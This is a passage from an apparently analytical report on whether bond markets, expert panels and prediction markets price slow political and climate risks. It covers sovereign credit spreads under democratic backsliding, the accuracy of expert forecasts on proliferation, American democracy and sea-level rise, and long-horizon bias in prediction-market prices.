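where h is the yearly chance of default and L is the share of their money that lenders lose when it happens. With a 2% chance and a loss of half the money, the spread is 1 percentage point. Weaker institutions could raise h, because a leader who no longer answers to parliament or the courts can borrow recklessly or refuse to pay. But investors usually want something on top for bearing the risk, so a spread can also rise because they have become more nervous, even if their forecast hasn't changed.

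When two governments borrow in different currencies, the spread also reflects expected changes in prices and exchange rates. The premium on a *credit default swap* (CDS) excludes most of these effects. A CDS is an insurance contract whose buyer pays the premium yearly and is compensated if the government defaults. In *Contingent Advantage?*, Ballard-Rosa, Mosley and Wellhausen (2019) point out that CDS datasets typically cover fewer than thirty governments and leave out many developing countries.

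Credit ratings, the letter grades that agencies such as Moody's and S&P give to borrowers, cover more countries but change slowly. In the data that Ballard-Rosa and colleagues used, ratings changed in only 2% of months, or about once every four years per country. Agencies also tend to respond to trouble rather than anticipate it, and high-risk governments may choose not to get a rating.

Politics often affects a country's credit rating through its budget. Good Authority's *Good to know sovereign debt* gives the example of France, which Moody's downgraded in December 2024 after parliament voted out Prime Minister Michel Barnier. Moody's doubted that the next government could stabilise the public finances. Moody's has reported that its ratings correlate highly with perceptions of electoral integrity, according to The Star's *Hacked elections can harm sovereign credit ratings, Moody's says*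 (2020). But rich countries tend to have both clean elections and sound finances, so this correlation doesn't show that agencies give countries higher ratings for having clean elections.

### Do democracies borrow more easily?

Political scientists call the supposed benefit the "democratic advantage". Schultz and Weingast argued that parliaments, courts and elections let creditors punish a government that defaults, which makes its promises to repay more credible. Their main historical example was Britain, which repeatedly out-borrowed France from the late seventeenth century onwards.

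Kalyanpur's *Does Democracy Pay?* reviews the long dispute that followed. Saiegh found that democracies in the developing world were more likely than autocracies to reschedule their debts and paid about the same interest. One likely reason is that many of their lenders were foreigners, who can't vote. Beaulieu, Cox and Saiegh later argued that such comparisons leave out the autocracies that lenders trust least, because those countries never enter the bond market or seek a rating. They found that democracies were about four times as likely to have a rating and, after correcting for the missing autocracies, that democracies also got better ratings.

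It is unclear which part of democracy reassures lenders. Dasgupta and Ziblatt studied 26 countries between 1800 and 1920 and found that government bond yields rose sharply after large extensions of the vote and stayed high for decades. New voters were poorer and cared less about repaying the rich. Cormier (2022) found that in developing countries, openness about public debt largely accounted for the apparent effect of democracy on creditworthiness. Democracy could still matter indirectly, since a free press and an independent parliament may be why a government publishes honest accounts. But the finding suggests that lenders would react more to falsified debt figures than to an unfair election.

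Ballard-Rosa and colleagues studied when investors care about politics. They used data on about 245,000 bonds that 131 governments issued between 1990 and 2016. They tested whether a country's democracy score and the yield on ten-year US Treasury bonds affected whether its government sold any new bonds in a given month. When Treasuries pay well, investors can earn a decent return without taking risks, so they can be choosy about which other governments they lend to.

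When Treasuries yielded 7%, a developing country that was one standard deviation more democratic was 24 percentage points more likely to issue bonds in a given month. When they yielded 5% or less, democracy made no reliable difference. Judicial independence, limits on the executive and transparency each showed the same pattern. The 24 points partly reflect large differences between countries. For a change in democracy of the size typical within one country, the figure was 13 points, compared with 8 for a similar change in income per person.

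The ten-year Treasury yield was last at 7% in the 1990s, so investors this century have rarely faced the conditions when democracy mattered most. The study also measures access to borrowing, not interest rates, so a government that sells bonds at a very high rate counts the same as one that borrows cheaply.

Argentina's bond sale in June 2017 shows how tolerant lenders can be. Investors placed $9.75 billion of orders for $2.75 billion of 100-year bonds yielding about 8%, even though the country had defaulted five times in the previous century and had been shut out of international markets for fifteen years until 2016. Argentina defaulted again in 2020.

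This can happen when money is cheap even if investors pay attention to politics and don't underestimate the chance of default. An investor with poor alternatives may accept a lower yield for a risk they judge correctly. Cheap money also makes default less likely, because a struggling government can repay old loans with new ones. *The Other China Shock* (Ahuja, Mosley and Rosendorff, 2026) offers another explanation, that Chinese lending has helped non-democracies sell bonds to private investors at little penalty.

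### Ratings and prices as democracy declines

Comparing democracies with autocracies reveals little about whether investors notice a slow decline. Yoo studied this directly, as Kalyanpur describes, using a dataset of democratic declines from V-Dem, a research project at the University of Gothenburg that scores countries' political institutions every year. Yoo matched each country that backslid with similar countries that did not, and found that democratic erosion was associated with rating downgrades.

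That is evidence against the idea that agencies ignore erosion. But matching can only account for differences that researchers have measured. A leader who weakens the courts may also overspend, and the downgrade could be a response to the spending. Investors also often raise a country's borrowing costs before the agencies act, so a late downgrade doesn't mean the market reacted late.

Hungary's democracy weakened for years while its creditworthiness improved. After Viktor Orbán's party won a two-thirds majority in 2010, it rewrote the constitution and weakened the courts and independent media. Hungary's score on V-Dem's liberal democracy index, which covers elections, civil liberties and checks on the executive, fell by roughly half between 2009 and 2019. In its 2020 report, V-Dem no longer classified the country as a democracy.

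Investors became alarmed about Hungary early. Moody's, S&P and Fitch all cut its debt below investment grade between November 2011 and January 2012, and S&P's reasons included doubts about the independence of oversight institutions. At that point, insuring Hungarian debt against default cost about 7% of the insured amount per year. By the end of 2016, it cost little more than 1% and all three agencies had restored investment grade, even though Hungary's democracy score had continued to fall.

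Bond prices seem to have tracked Hungary's finances more closely than the decline of its institutions. Those finances were fragile during the euro crisis, then improved as the government cut its deficit and its foreign-currency debt. An investor who sold in early 2012 for fear of what Orbán would do to the courts would have lost money, even though the fear was justified. Weaker institutions did eventually have a financial cost, more than a decade into the decline. In December 2022, the European Union suspended billions of euros of funding over corruption and the rule of law, and a month later S&P lowered Hungary's rating by one grade, partly because of uncertainty about EU money.

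### The United States in 2025 and 2026

The American decline was much faster. The V-Dem Institute (2026) reported that the US liberal democracy score fell by 24% in a single year, moving the country from 20th to 51st place out of 179. The report describes how power rapidly concentrated in the presidency, with pressure on the courts, the civil service and the press. V-Dem scores election quality only in years with a national election, so the election components of the index had not yet changed. The scores are also expert judgments, and political scientists disagree about how well such experts foresee democratic decline.

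Moody's took away the country's top rating in 2025, which brought it into line with S&P and Fitch, as *Credit Agencies Disagreement on Sovereign Debt Levels* notes. But Moody's acted in May, only a few months into the year V-Dem was scoring, and cited debt and interest costs. S&P had made its cut in August 2011, days after Congress voted to raise the debt ceiling. Fitch followed in 2023 and cited an "erosion of governance", mainly meaning repeated fights over the budget. The agencies had thus noticed one kind of institutional weakness, the kind that affects repayment, long before V-Dem's score dropped.

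Lustig argues in *America's Risky Debt* (2026) that investors have stopped treating Treasuries as perfectly safe, while the Federal Reserve and financial regulators still do. Before the 2008 financial crisis, investors accepted yields on Treasuries that averaged 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points below those on top-rated corporate bonds, after adjusting for the corporate bonds' default risk. Since 2022, that gap has been close to zero. Between 2017 and 2025, ten-year Treasuries yielded on average about 0.2 points more than the government bonds of other rich countries, after converting the payments into dollars.

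Lustig also cites research on days when investors learned that future deficits would be larger than expected. Treasury yields barely moved on those days until 2019, but have risen on them since the pandemic. CDS prices did not respond systematically, which makes sense because lenders to a government that borrows in a currency it can print have more reason to fear inflation than outright default. A researcher who looked only at CDS prices would miss the inflation risk. From 1942 to 1951, the Federal Reserve held long-term yields at 2.5% to help pay for the war. Inflation reached 14% in 1947, and bondholders lost roughly a third of their real wealth without any default.

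The shift in Treasury prices began years before 2025, so it can't be a response to the decline that V-Dem recorded that year. Some of it may not reflect fiscal risk either. Lustig acknowledges that supply shocks, such as the pandemic and tariffs, can make shares and bonds fall together, but he points out that these shocks should also hit other rich countries' bonds, and Treasuries have lost value relative to those bonds. Regulation has also limited how many Treasuries large banks can hold, and hedge funds that rely on borrowed money have taken the banks' place. Lustig attributes these problems partly to fiscal risk.

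If Lustig is right, investors noticed the danger before the Federal Reserve did, but they may still have noticed it late. Official projections had shown American debt rising for decades, and bond yields hardly responded to news about deficits until 2020. Lustig thinks investors used to expect future taxes to pay for new spending and lost confidence in this after the pandemic. That would be a sensible change of mind rather than a delayed reaction. The United States has not had a debt crisis that would settle who was right.

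Calm bond yields are weak evidence of safety. Britain's government announced £45 billion of unfunded tax cuts in September 2022, after a period of calm yields. The ten-year yield jumped from about 3.5% to above 4.5% within four trading days, and the Bank of England had to intervene. Lustig thinks the government had overestimated how much it could borrow because the market had been calm. He adds that when central banks buy bonds to calm the market, they suppress the rise in yields that would serve as a warning.

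States United (2023) warned that an erosion of democracy could raise borrowing costs, but also that it is hard to "flee to safety" when the United States is usually the safe place. Treasury yields could therefore stay low during a political decline, even if investors are worried, because large investors have no better place to put their money. Lustig's comparison with other rich countries suggests that this protection has weakened, at least for long-term bonds.

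### Is the spread too small?

Investors seem to demand compensation for political risk, and may even demand too much. Bruegel's *The growing impact of political risk on financial markets* (2026) reports on a portfolio that buys assets in countries with poor political-risk ratings and sells short those in countries with good ones. The portfolio earned about 6% a year in shares, 4% in bonds and 4.5% in currencies. If investors neglected political risk, assets in the riskier countries would be overpriced and would later earn low returns. Investors can't avoid the risk by lending to many countries, because more than half of the variation in the ratings across 42 countries comes from a shared global component.

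*Are bad governments a threat to sovereign defaults?* (Ajovalasit, Consiglio and colleagues, 2025) finds that a 10-point fall on the 100-point scale raises government bond yields by 1.06 percentage points on average. For a country whose debt equals its yearly income, that eventually adds about 1% of national income to its annual interest bill.

These results do not rule out neglect of slow decay. The rating combines twelve components, including war, corruption and religious tension as well as democratic accountability, so a stable autocracy might score better than a turbulent democracy. Different political-risk ratings also agree poorly. Bruegel finds that they average at most 0.25 on a standard measure of agreement, below the usual acceptable minimum of 0.667. And the good returns may reflect a peso problem, in which the disasters that investors feared happened not to occur.

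A small spread may also be correct because democratic decay often does not lead to default. Boese-Schlosser's *Democracy in decline* counts 54 collapses of democratic regimes between 1999 and 2023. S&P counts 45 government defaults on foreign-currency debt since 2000, according to ThePrint. Even if every default had followed a different collapse, nine collapses would not have been followed by a default, and in fact some defaulters, such as Argentina, remained democracies.

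If about 130 governments borrow from investors, 45 defaults in 25 years is a rate of about 1.4% a year. Suppose the collapse of a democracy doubles this to 2.8% and lenders lose half their money in a default. The fair spread then rises by 0.7 percentage points. If gradual erosion raises the chance of default by only a fifth, the fair increase is 0.14 points, which would be almost impossible to see among ordinary price movements. We should therefore expect a barely visible reaction to erosion whether investors are well informed or inattentive.

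Some kinds of political decay matter more to lenders than others, however. S&P found that defaults often followed heavy government borrowing combined with unpredictable policies and a central bank that lacked independence. A leader who takes control of the central bank therefore threatens lenders more directly than one who harasses journalists.

Lenders can even gain from a government that breaks the law. Wellhausen, whose research Kalyanpur also reviews, found that bondholders did not object when a government seized a foreign company's assets in a way that brought in revenue, because the government could then repay its debts more easily. But Biglaiser, Lee and Yoo (2025), in *Foreign asset expropriation and sovereign bond ratings in the developing world*, found that such seizures lowered ratings. A researcher could therefore find that markets punished or rewarded the same event, depending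 on the measure.

Much of the harm from decaying institutions does not affect lenders. *The economic consequences of democratic backsliding* (Boese-Schlosser, Desbordes and colleagues, 2025) studied American states between 2000 and 2023 and found that backsliding did not systematically lower income per person but did increase inequality. A state can collect taxes and repay its debts just as well when its residents have less say in how it is run, so an accurate bond price would not reflect that loss.

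Slow decay also takes longer than the term of a typical bond. Outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, the bonds in Ballard-Rosa and colleagues' data ran for five years on average. If weakened courts make default more likely only after ten years, a five-year bond shouldn't pay any extra interest today. Even for a 100-year bond like Argentina's, payments due after the first thirty years make up only about a tenth of the value at a yield of 8%, so its buyers had little reason to think about Argentine politics after 2047.

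## Expert panels scored against what happened

A government's borrowing costs reflect investors' political expectations only where politics affects repayment. Asking experts for probabilities avoids that problem, and researchers can later compare those probabilities with what happened. Three sets of expert forecasts are old enough to check, covering nuclear weapons and national borders, threats to American democracy, and climate change. Experts overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons and the threats to democracy, slightly underestimated border changes, and were mostly right about warming but too optimistic about melting ice sheets. If they generally gave slow risks too little weight, they should have been too optimistic in all three sets.

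### Nuclear weapons and borders over 25 years

Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 people made in 1997. Both groups estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would declare itself a nuclear power and carry out a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group did the same for 40 possible border changes, from a new boundary between Russia and Ukraine to the secession of part of Canada. The researchers chose cases in which change seemed possible but unlikely, so the base rates partly reflect their choices, and adding Iceland and Fiji to the nuclear list would have made proliferation look rarer.

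India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea in 2006. Pakistan and North Korea were on the list both years the questions were asked, and India was on it once, so the right answer was yes for 5 of the 42 nuclear questions over 25 years. Nine of the 40 borders changed.

| 25-year forecasts | Nuclear weapons | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| Share of events that happened | 12% | 23% |
| Average forecast minus that share | +6 points | −3 points |
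| Brier score, experts | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Brier score, non-experts | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Brier score, forecasting no change | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Brier score, forecasting the eventual base rate | 0.10 | 0.17 |

The experts were people who had worked or written on the subject. They forecast nuclear weapons clearly better than non-experts did. Over 25 years, they gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that later tested a weapon and 9% to the rest, compared with 52% and 13% for non-experts. In 1997, one forecaster named South Asia and North Korea as the places to worry about and put North Korea 5 to 10 years away from a weapon. North Korea first tested one nine years later. Expertise didn't help with border changes. Experts gave an average probability of 37% to the changes that happened and non-experts gave 41%, while both gave 14% to the changes that didn't happen.

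Tetlock and colleagues had expected nuclear specialists to exaggerate the danger that makes their field important. The specialists' 25-year forecasts were 4 points too high on average, but non-experts' forecasts were 6 points too high. Border forecasts were too low by 3 points over 5 years, 1 point over 10 years and 3 points over 25 years. Tetlock and colleagues call only the five-year shortfall statistically significant, although their 25-year confidence interval for all forecasters (1 to 5 points too low) also excludes zero.

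These errors look much smaller when counted as events. An average forecast of 20% for 40 borders means expecting eight changes in 25 years, and nine happened. Over five years, the forecasters in effect expected about three changes, and there were four. On nuclear weapons, they expected about seven yes answers, and there were five. If Iran had tested a weapon by 2013, there would have been seven, and the overestimate would have almost disappeared.

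The confidence intervals are too narrow to allow for this kind of luck. With 40 independent borders and a true risk of 10%, chance would typically move the observed rate by about 5 percentage points in either direction. The borders were not independent, since seven of the nine changes involved Ethiopia, Russia or Serbia. So the study is good evidence that experts can tell likely proliferators from unlikely ones 25 years ahead, but weak evidence that they systematically underestimate or overestimate slow political change.

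### How the forecasts grew with time

In the same data, forecasts rose by an average of 4 points between 5 and 10 years and by another 8 points between 10 and 25. To check whether people raised their forecasts enough for the longer periods, Tetlock and colleagues applied the compounding formula to each person's five-year forecast. A 20% chance over five years, for example, implies 36% over ten years and 67% over 25. Most people whose five-year forecast was 10% or higher gave later forecasts that were lower than the formula implied. Nuclear experts' forecasts came closest to it.

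Tetlock and colleagues suspect that people anchored on their first number and adjusted it too little. They acknowledge that the formula assumes a constant risk, but reject a changing risk as the explanation for the gap in this period.

Their border data give some reason to doubt that. Four of the nine changes came in the first five years, one in the next five, and four in the last fifteen. Compounding the true five-year rate of 10% gives 41% over 25 years, almost twice the actual share. A few unstable borders changed early, and most of the others never did. So forecasters whose estimates grew more slowly than compounding implies were right about borders as a group, whatever their reasoning. For nuclear weapons, the five-year rate of 1 in 42 compounds to about 11% over 25 years, close to the actual 12%.

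The answer scale also distorted the forecasts. People could choose only 0%, 10%, 20% and so on, and the researchers told them to enter zero for any probability closer to zero than to 10%. As a result, 65% of all answers were zero. Someone who saw a 4% chance over five years had to enter 0%, and compounding that over a longer period still gives 0%. If the zeros stood for an average belief of 2%, this rounding lowered the average forecast by 1.3 percentage points, almost half of the five-year shortfall on borders. Rounding other answers up, such as from 7% to 10%, would have offset some of that.

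Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. The long-range questions were a sideline in a larger project, the 1988 group included only four nuclear experts, and people spent about a minute on each country. These conditions make the nuclear experts' success more impressive, but haste could also explain a small bias in either direction.

The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. Nuclear experts said 5% over 10 years and 11% over 25, and the others said 13% and 18%. No one did, so the experts scored better. If someone had used one before 2007, the experts would have scored worse, with an average logarithmic penalty of 3.21 against 2.63 for the others. We can't tell from this one outcome which group judged the risk better.

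The two groups gave almost the same forecasts for a century, 40% and 42%. The experts' figure is close to what their 25-year forecast of 11% implies, since 11% compounds to 37% over 100 years. The others' 25-year forecast of 18% compounds to 55%, so by that standard their century forecast was too low.

### Forecasts of damage to American democracy

Political scientists have made many more forecasts about the United States, mostly over shorter periods. Since 2017, the research group Bright Line Watch has regularly surveyed hundreds of American political scientists about the country's democracy. Little's *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events* scored their forecasts of 69 events that would be clearly bad for democracy. The forecasts came from four surveys, and an average of about 250 experts judged each event. On average, the experts gave these events about a 45% chance,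 but only 22% happened. In the October 2024 survey, the average forecast was 44%, and 11% of the events happened.

The experts were well calibrated only when they thought an event was very unlikely. Events that individual experts gave less than a 10% chance happened 3% of the time, compared with an average forecast of 5%. Events given a 40% to 50% chance happened less than a quarter of the time, and those given more than a 90% chance happened 61% of the time.

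Individual forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.20, better than the 0.25 for always saying 50% but worse than the 0.17 for always saying 22%, the share of events that eventually happened. But the experts' median forecasts did distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. Of the 16 events with a median forecast above 75%, 13 happened, compared with only 1 of the 40 with a median below 50%. The median forecasts were too pessimistic mainly when they were below 75%, and later adjusting for this made them much more accurate.

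The 69 events provide less evidence than their number suggests, because many depended on each other. Just before the presidential election, the median expert in Bright Line Watch's *America Confronts the State of Its Politics in 2024* (2024) saw an 82% chance that Donald Trump would attack the shift towards Democrats as officials counted mail votes, an 80% chance that he would encourage violence during voting or counting, and a 40% chance that disputes over the result would lead to more than ten deaths. Trump won, Kamala Harris conceded quickly, and Little counts none of these events as having happened. If Harris had won narrowly, several of these forecasts might have looked good. Little acknowledges that the outcomes were correlated but thinks the gap is too large, and too consistent across surveys, to be chance.

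The experts who studied American politics were the least pessimistic, though they still overestimated the risks by almost 20 points. Experts who rated American democracy lowest were among the most pessimistic, and their forecasts were only slightly better than giving every event a 50% chance. Users of the forecasting platform Metaculus, who had an incentive to be accurate, gave lower probabilities to many of the events in a later survey.

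Most of these questions were about whether a particular act, such as an indictment or a pardon, would happen within months or a few years. An expert may overestimate the chance of each dramatic act and still underestimate the gradual weakening of courts and legislatures. So we also need to know how well the experts forecast the overall condition of American democracy.

### Did the experts foresee the fall in their own ratings?

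In each survey, experts rate American democracy from 0 to 100, and in some they also forecast the rating they will give in a later year. Several of these forecasts are for 2027.

| Survey | Rating at the time | Rating expected in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 67 | 60 |
| October 2024, before the election | 69 | 48 if Trump won, 77 if Harris won |
| November 2024, after the election | 67 | 53 |
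| February 2025 | 55 | 47 |

Bright Line Watch's *America Looks Ahead to a Second Trump Term* (2024) shows that experts became more hopeful after the election, raising their forecast for 2027 from 48 to 53. The rating fell to 53 in April 2025, so the decline they had expected by 2027 took about five months. They were right about the direction of the change and close on its size, but they badly underestimated its speed.

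Before the election, they gave Trump a 48% chance of winning. Weighting their two forecasts by these odds gives an expected rating of about 63 in 2027, but that average alone would have hidden how strongly they thought the rating depended on who won.

The experts seem to have underestimated how fast the rating would fall, and then may have overestimated how long it would keep falling. In February 2025, they expected it to drop from 55 to 47 by 2027, according to Bright Line Watch's *Accelerated transgressions in the second Trump presidency* (2025). Dartmouth's *U.S. Democracy Rankings Remain Stable But With a Red Flag* (2025) reports that they still expected further decline that September. Instead, the rating rose to 60 by July 2026, according to Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026). It could still fall in 2027, so nobody can score these forecasts yet.

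The forecast made furthest ahead currently looks best. Apollo Surveys' *threats to democracy* reports that in October 2022 experts expected a rating of 60 in five years. That matches the July 2026 rating, but only because the rating fell well below 60 and then partly recovered. In April 2025, the same forecast would have looked too optimistic.

A more basic problem with all these comparisons is that the experts provide both the forecast and the outcome. If they became gloomier while the country stayed the same, their gloomy forecasts would still come true. So the fall from 67 to 53 can test how well they predicted their own later judgment, but not whether that judgment was right.

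### Are expert ratings of democracy too gloomy?

In 2023, the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng compared expert ratings of democracy around the world with indicators that require little judgment, such as how often ruling parties lose elections. The ratings had worsened in recent years, but the indicators had not shown a similar decline. Little and Meng suggested that leaders might be weakening democracy in subtle ways that simple indicators don't capture, or that media coverage of democratic decline might have made experts stricter. They thought both could be true, but that expert bias probably accounted for at least some of the difference.

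Bergeron-Boutin, Carey and colleagues, in *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion*, looked for signs of such bias in the Bright Line Watch surveys, which most of them help to run. If alarmed experts were more likely to take part, regular participants should have given lower ratings than occasional ones, but they did not. If alarming media coverage were responsible, heavy Twitter users might have rated democracy lower, but in October 2022 all groups gave American democracy similar ratings: 66 from those who posted about it at least weekly, 68 from other Twitter users and 65 from non-users. Experts whom V-Dem had invited to rate countries gave higher ratings than other political scientists for 12 of 13 countries.

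These tests compare some political scientists with others, so they can't detect a bias that the whole profession shares, as Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues acknowledge. They also found that experts consistently rated American democracy about 10 points higher than the public did. That makes it harder to call the experts alarmist, although both groups may be too gloomy.

Little's forecasting study gets closer to an answer because it compares experts' forecasts with what happened. It suggests that the profession is too pessimistic, at least about bad events in the United States. Experts whose forecasts were roughly unbiased rated American democracy at 70 on average, compared with 65 for all experts, which supports Little and Meng's suspicion that pessimism affects ratings. But specialists in American politics were the most accurate, which supports Little and Meng's critics, who argue that using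 country experts reduces the bias.

However, a constant bias can't explain the fall from 67 to 53, because it would lower both ratings equally. Bias could explain the fall only if the experts had become much more pessimistic within five months. That is possible, since their ratings usually resemble those of Democrats, whose party had just lost. Most of the experts' drop had also come by February 2025, when Democrats among the public had lowered their rating from 60 to 49 and Republicans had not lowered theirs. But Bright Line Watch's *Violence, redistricting, and democratic norms in Trump's America* (2025) reports a similar decline in Democrats' and Republicans' ratings in April, and V-Dem also recorded a steep decline that year. Experts probably responded to real events, even if some of them overreacted.

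The midterm elections of November 2026 gave the optimists some support. The political scientist Frances Lee had predicted that they would follow the normal pattern of American midterms. In Sides and Lee's *What the midterm showed about American democracy* (2026), she said her optimism had been "too cautious", because turnout was the second-highest for a midterm in more than a century and voters had punished an unpopular president in the usual way. But elections can still work when courts are weaker or the civil service is less independent, which were among the experts' main concerns.

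### Temperature projections and sea-level projections

Climate forecasts don't have this problem, because thermometers and satellites record the outcome. The main difficulty is that they depend on future emissions. A scientist may understand the climate perfectly and still project too much warming if people burn less coal than expected.

In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), Hausfather and colleagues tested 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007. Ten matched the later warming within the margin of error. To separate errors in the models from errors in their assumed inputs, the researchers also compared how much warming each model produced per unit of *radiative forcing*, the change in the planet's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other influences. A model that assumed 20% too much forcing and therefore projected 20% too much warming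 would pass this second test. Fourteen of the 17 projections passed. James Hansen's main scenario from 1988, one of the best-known failures, projected about 50% too much warming, mostly because it assumed too much forcing.

The record on sea level is more mixed. In 1990, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, projected that the sea would rise about 20 centimetres by 2030 if emissions kept growing unchecked. That is an average of 5 millimetres a year, and the sea has so far risen at about two-thirds of that rate. Here too, emissions assumptions account for some of the error.

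The next IPCC assessment, from the mid-1990s, did much better. *Evaluating IPCC Projections of Global Sea-Level Change From the Pre-Satellite Era* (Törnqvist and colleagues, 2025) compared its central projection with about 30 years of satellite measurements. The IPCC had projected a rise of almost 8 centimetres, and the sea rose 9. But the close match was partly luck, because errors partly cancelled out. The IPCC had underestimated the contribution of melting ice sheets by more than 2 centimetres. Since the total was only about 1 centimetre too low, its estimates for the other sources, such as glaciers and the expansion of warming water, must together have been about 1 centimetre too high.

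The IPCC's sea-level projections from the 2000s were too low. *Comparing climate projections to observations up to 2011* (Rahmstorf, Foster and Cazenave, 2012) found that the sea had risen by 3.2 millimetres a year since 1993, while the IPCC's best estimate for the same period was 2.0. The 1990 projection was too high, so a critic who looked at only one set of projections could accuse the IPCC of either exaggeration or complacency.

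The errors about ice are more consistent. In the mid-1990s, the IPCC's central estimate was that Antarctica would slightly lower sea level by 2100, because more snow would fall on it. Satellite measurements show that Antarctica instead raised sea level by about 7 millimetres between 1992 and 2020, and Greenland raised it by nearly 14. Floating Arctic ice, which has little effect on sea level, also shrank faster than scientists had projected. Its area at the end of summer fell by 7.8% per decade between 1953 and 2006, compared with an average of 2.5% in climate models, according to Stroeve and colleagues' *Arctic sea ice decline* (2007).

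### Caution among scientists

Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?*, argue that such errors are part of a pattern, because scientists value restraint, scepticism and moderation and so tend to prefer the less alarming estimate when the evidence is uncertain. Their cases include predictions of Arctic ozone loss and assessments of whether the West Antarctic ice sheet might disintegrate. Hansen had similarly argued in *Scientific Reticence and Sea Level Rise* (2007) that scientists worried too much about seeming alarmist and too little about the danger of warning too late.

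This would be a serious problem for anyone who relies on expert panels, because averaging many forecasts doesn't remove caution that they all share. It could also explain why political scientists and climate scientists make opposite errors. Bright Line Watch's experts answer a quick survey anonymously, while the IPCC's authors sign their forecasts, must agree on a text and expect hostile critics to examine it.

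But the successful temperature projections are evidence against a general bias towards caution. The same scientific community made them under the same norms and political pressure, and they did not consistently underestimate warming. Brysse and colleagues also chose cases that illustrate their idea, so these cases can't show how common the pattern is. A fair test would take a complete list of past projections and count how many were too low.

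The boldest warnings have not proved more accurate so far either. In 2007, to illustrate how quickly ice loss could accelerate, Hansen supposed that ice sheets would add 1 centimetre to sea level between 2005 and 2015 and that this amount would double every decade, for a total of more than 5 metres by 2095. On that path, ice sheets would have added about 2 millimetres a year after 2015, but they added only about 1 millimetre a year from 2016 to 2020. Hansen offered the doubling as a possibility, not a forecast, and five years of data can't rule out later acceleration, but the example shows that correcting for caution can lead to overestimates.

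### What happens when a forecast leaves something out

Scientists in the 1990s understood ice sheets less well than air temperature, which explains the errors without a general bias. They could model how greenhouse gases warm the atmosphere, but they knew little about how warm seawater melts Antarctic glaciers from below. Greenland's glaciers also flowed into the sea faster than expected. The models handled some of these processes badly and left out others.

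In 2007, the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s, but acknowledged that this range excluded future rapid changes in ice flow, which scientists did not understand well enough. It added that the upper values would be 10 to 20 centimetres higher if ice flow increased in proportion to warming, and that it could not exclude even larger rises. Readers who missed the caveat could easily take 59 centimetres as the worst case. The danger also seemed to have shrunk since the previous report, which had an upper figure of 88 centimetres, but the two ranges did not cover the same things.

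To see how an omission lowers an estimate, we can write the total rise as

T = M + U

where M is the part that scientists can model and U is the part they can't. Publishing M alone gives the same number as assuming that U is zero. Suppose M is 40 centimetres, and there is a 20% chance that part of an ice sheet collapses and adds another 50. The expected rise is then 40 + 0.2 × 50, or 50 centimetres, so the published estimate is 10 centimetres too low.

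The effect on the worst case is larger. Including the collapse raises the chance that the sea rises by more than 80 centimetres from zero to 20%, but the median stays at 40 centimetres. The median forecast will probably prove accurate, since the collapse has an 80% chance of not happening. A central projection can therefore have a good record for decades even though it leaves out most of the danger. This matters to anyone who cares mainly about extreme outcomes, such as the investors in school bonds, who seem to have paid more attention to the range of sea-level projections than to the median.

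Leaving out a process lowers the estimate only if that process would, on balance, make the harm worse. Extra snowfall on Antarctica lowers sea level, so leaving it out would raise the estimate. Political forecasters can make the same kind of mistake, since they may find it easier to imagine what a president could do to weaken democracy than how judges, officials and voters will respond. Leaving out those responses would make a forecast too pessimistic, which could partly explain Bright Line Watch's errors, though Little did not test this explanation.

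In its 2021 assessment, the IPCC reported the poorly understood ice processes separately. For a future with very high emissions, it gave a likely sea-level rise of 63 to 101 centimetres by 2100, but warned that it could not rule out a rise close to 2 metres. It did not give the higher figure a probability, so even in 2100 nobody will be able to judge whether the warning was well calibrated.

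## Prediction markets and forecasting tournaments over long horizons

People in prediction markets and forecasting tournaments must give a number for every event, so researchers can eventually score all the forecasts. Prediction markets tend to overprice unlikely events that are far in the future. Tournament forecasters have greatly underestimated progress in AI but overestimated progress in climate technology.

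### Money tied up for ten years

Traders in a prediction market buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Journalists often report a price of 8 cents as an 8% chance. But traders usually earn no interest on the money they have tied up in a contract, which matters a great deal if the contract takes ten years to pay out.

Suppose an event has a 2% chance of happening in the next ten years, but its contract trades at 8 cents. Someone who knows the true chance can bet against the event by paying 92 cents for a 98% chance of $1. The expected gain is 6 cents, or about 0.6% a year, compared with 4% a year from a ten-year investment at that rate. Even a trader certain that the event wouldn't happen would earn only 0.8% a year, so the price stays too high. It would have to reach about 34 cents before the expected return from betting against the event reached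 4% a year.

By contrast, these markets underprice likely events. If an event has a 90% chance of happening within ten years, a buyer who wants to earn 4% a year will pay at most 61 cents for a contract that pays $1 if it does. A market could therefore overstate the chance of a sudden catastrophe and understate the chance of a harm that is already well under way.

Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, worked out what this does to prices. If the price is p and a trader thinks the chance is q, the trader will

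buy only if q > p × b

bet against the event only if 1 − q > (1 − p) × b

where b is the amount a trader would want later in return for giving up $1 now. If the price is 80 cents and b is 1.1, buyers must think the chance is above 88%, which is 8 points more than the price. People who bet against the event need only think the chance is below 78%, because they put up 20 cents rather than 80. As b rises, more buyers than sellers usually drop out, and the price falls towards 50 cents. For unlikely events, it rises towards 50 cents.

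The model can't explain why anyone trades at very high or very low prices. If savings accounts pay 5%, nobody should trade at above 95 cents or below 5 cents when a contract has a year or more to run, but people do. Page and Clemen suggest that some of these traders enjoy gambling or want to influence what others think of the odds. A few people who aren't mainly trying to make money may therefore set the price of a contract on a distant catastrophe.

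### How accurate are prices at longer horizons?

Page and Clemen tested their model on 1,787 markets from Intrade, an early online exchange. Events priced at 20 cents happened 15.3% of the time, and events priced at 80 cents happened 87.4% of the time. In political markets, the figures were 10.9% and 92.8%. Prices were further off when contracts had more than 100 days to run.

Locked-up money may not explain all of this bias. Buying contracts priced above 50 cents and betting against those priced below earned an average of 9.55% in the later half of the data. Traders would have had to discount the future at about 25% a year for that profit not to be worth the wait. The bias also persisted even though Intrade paid interest on large balances.

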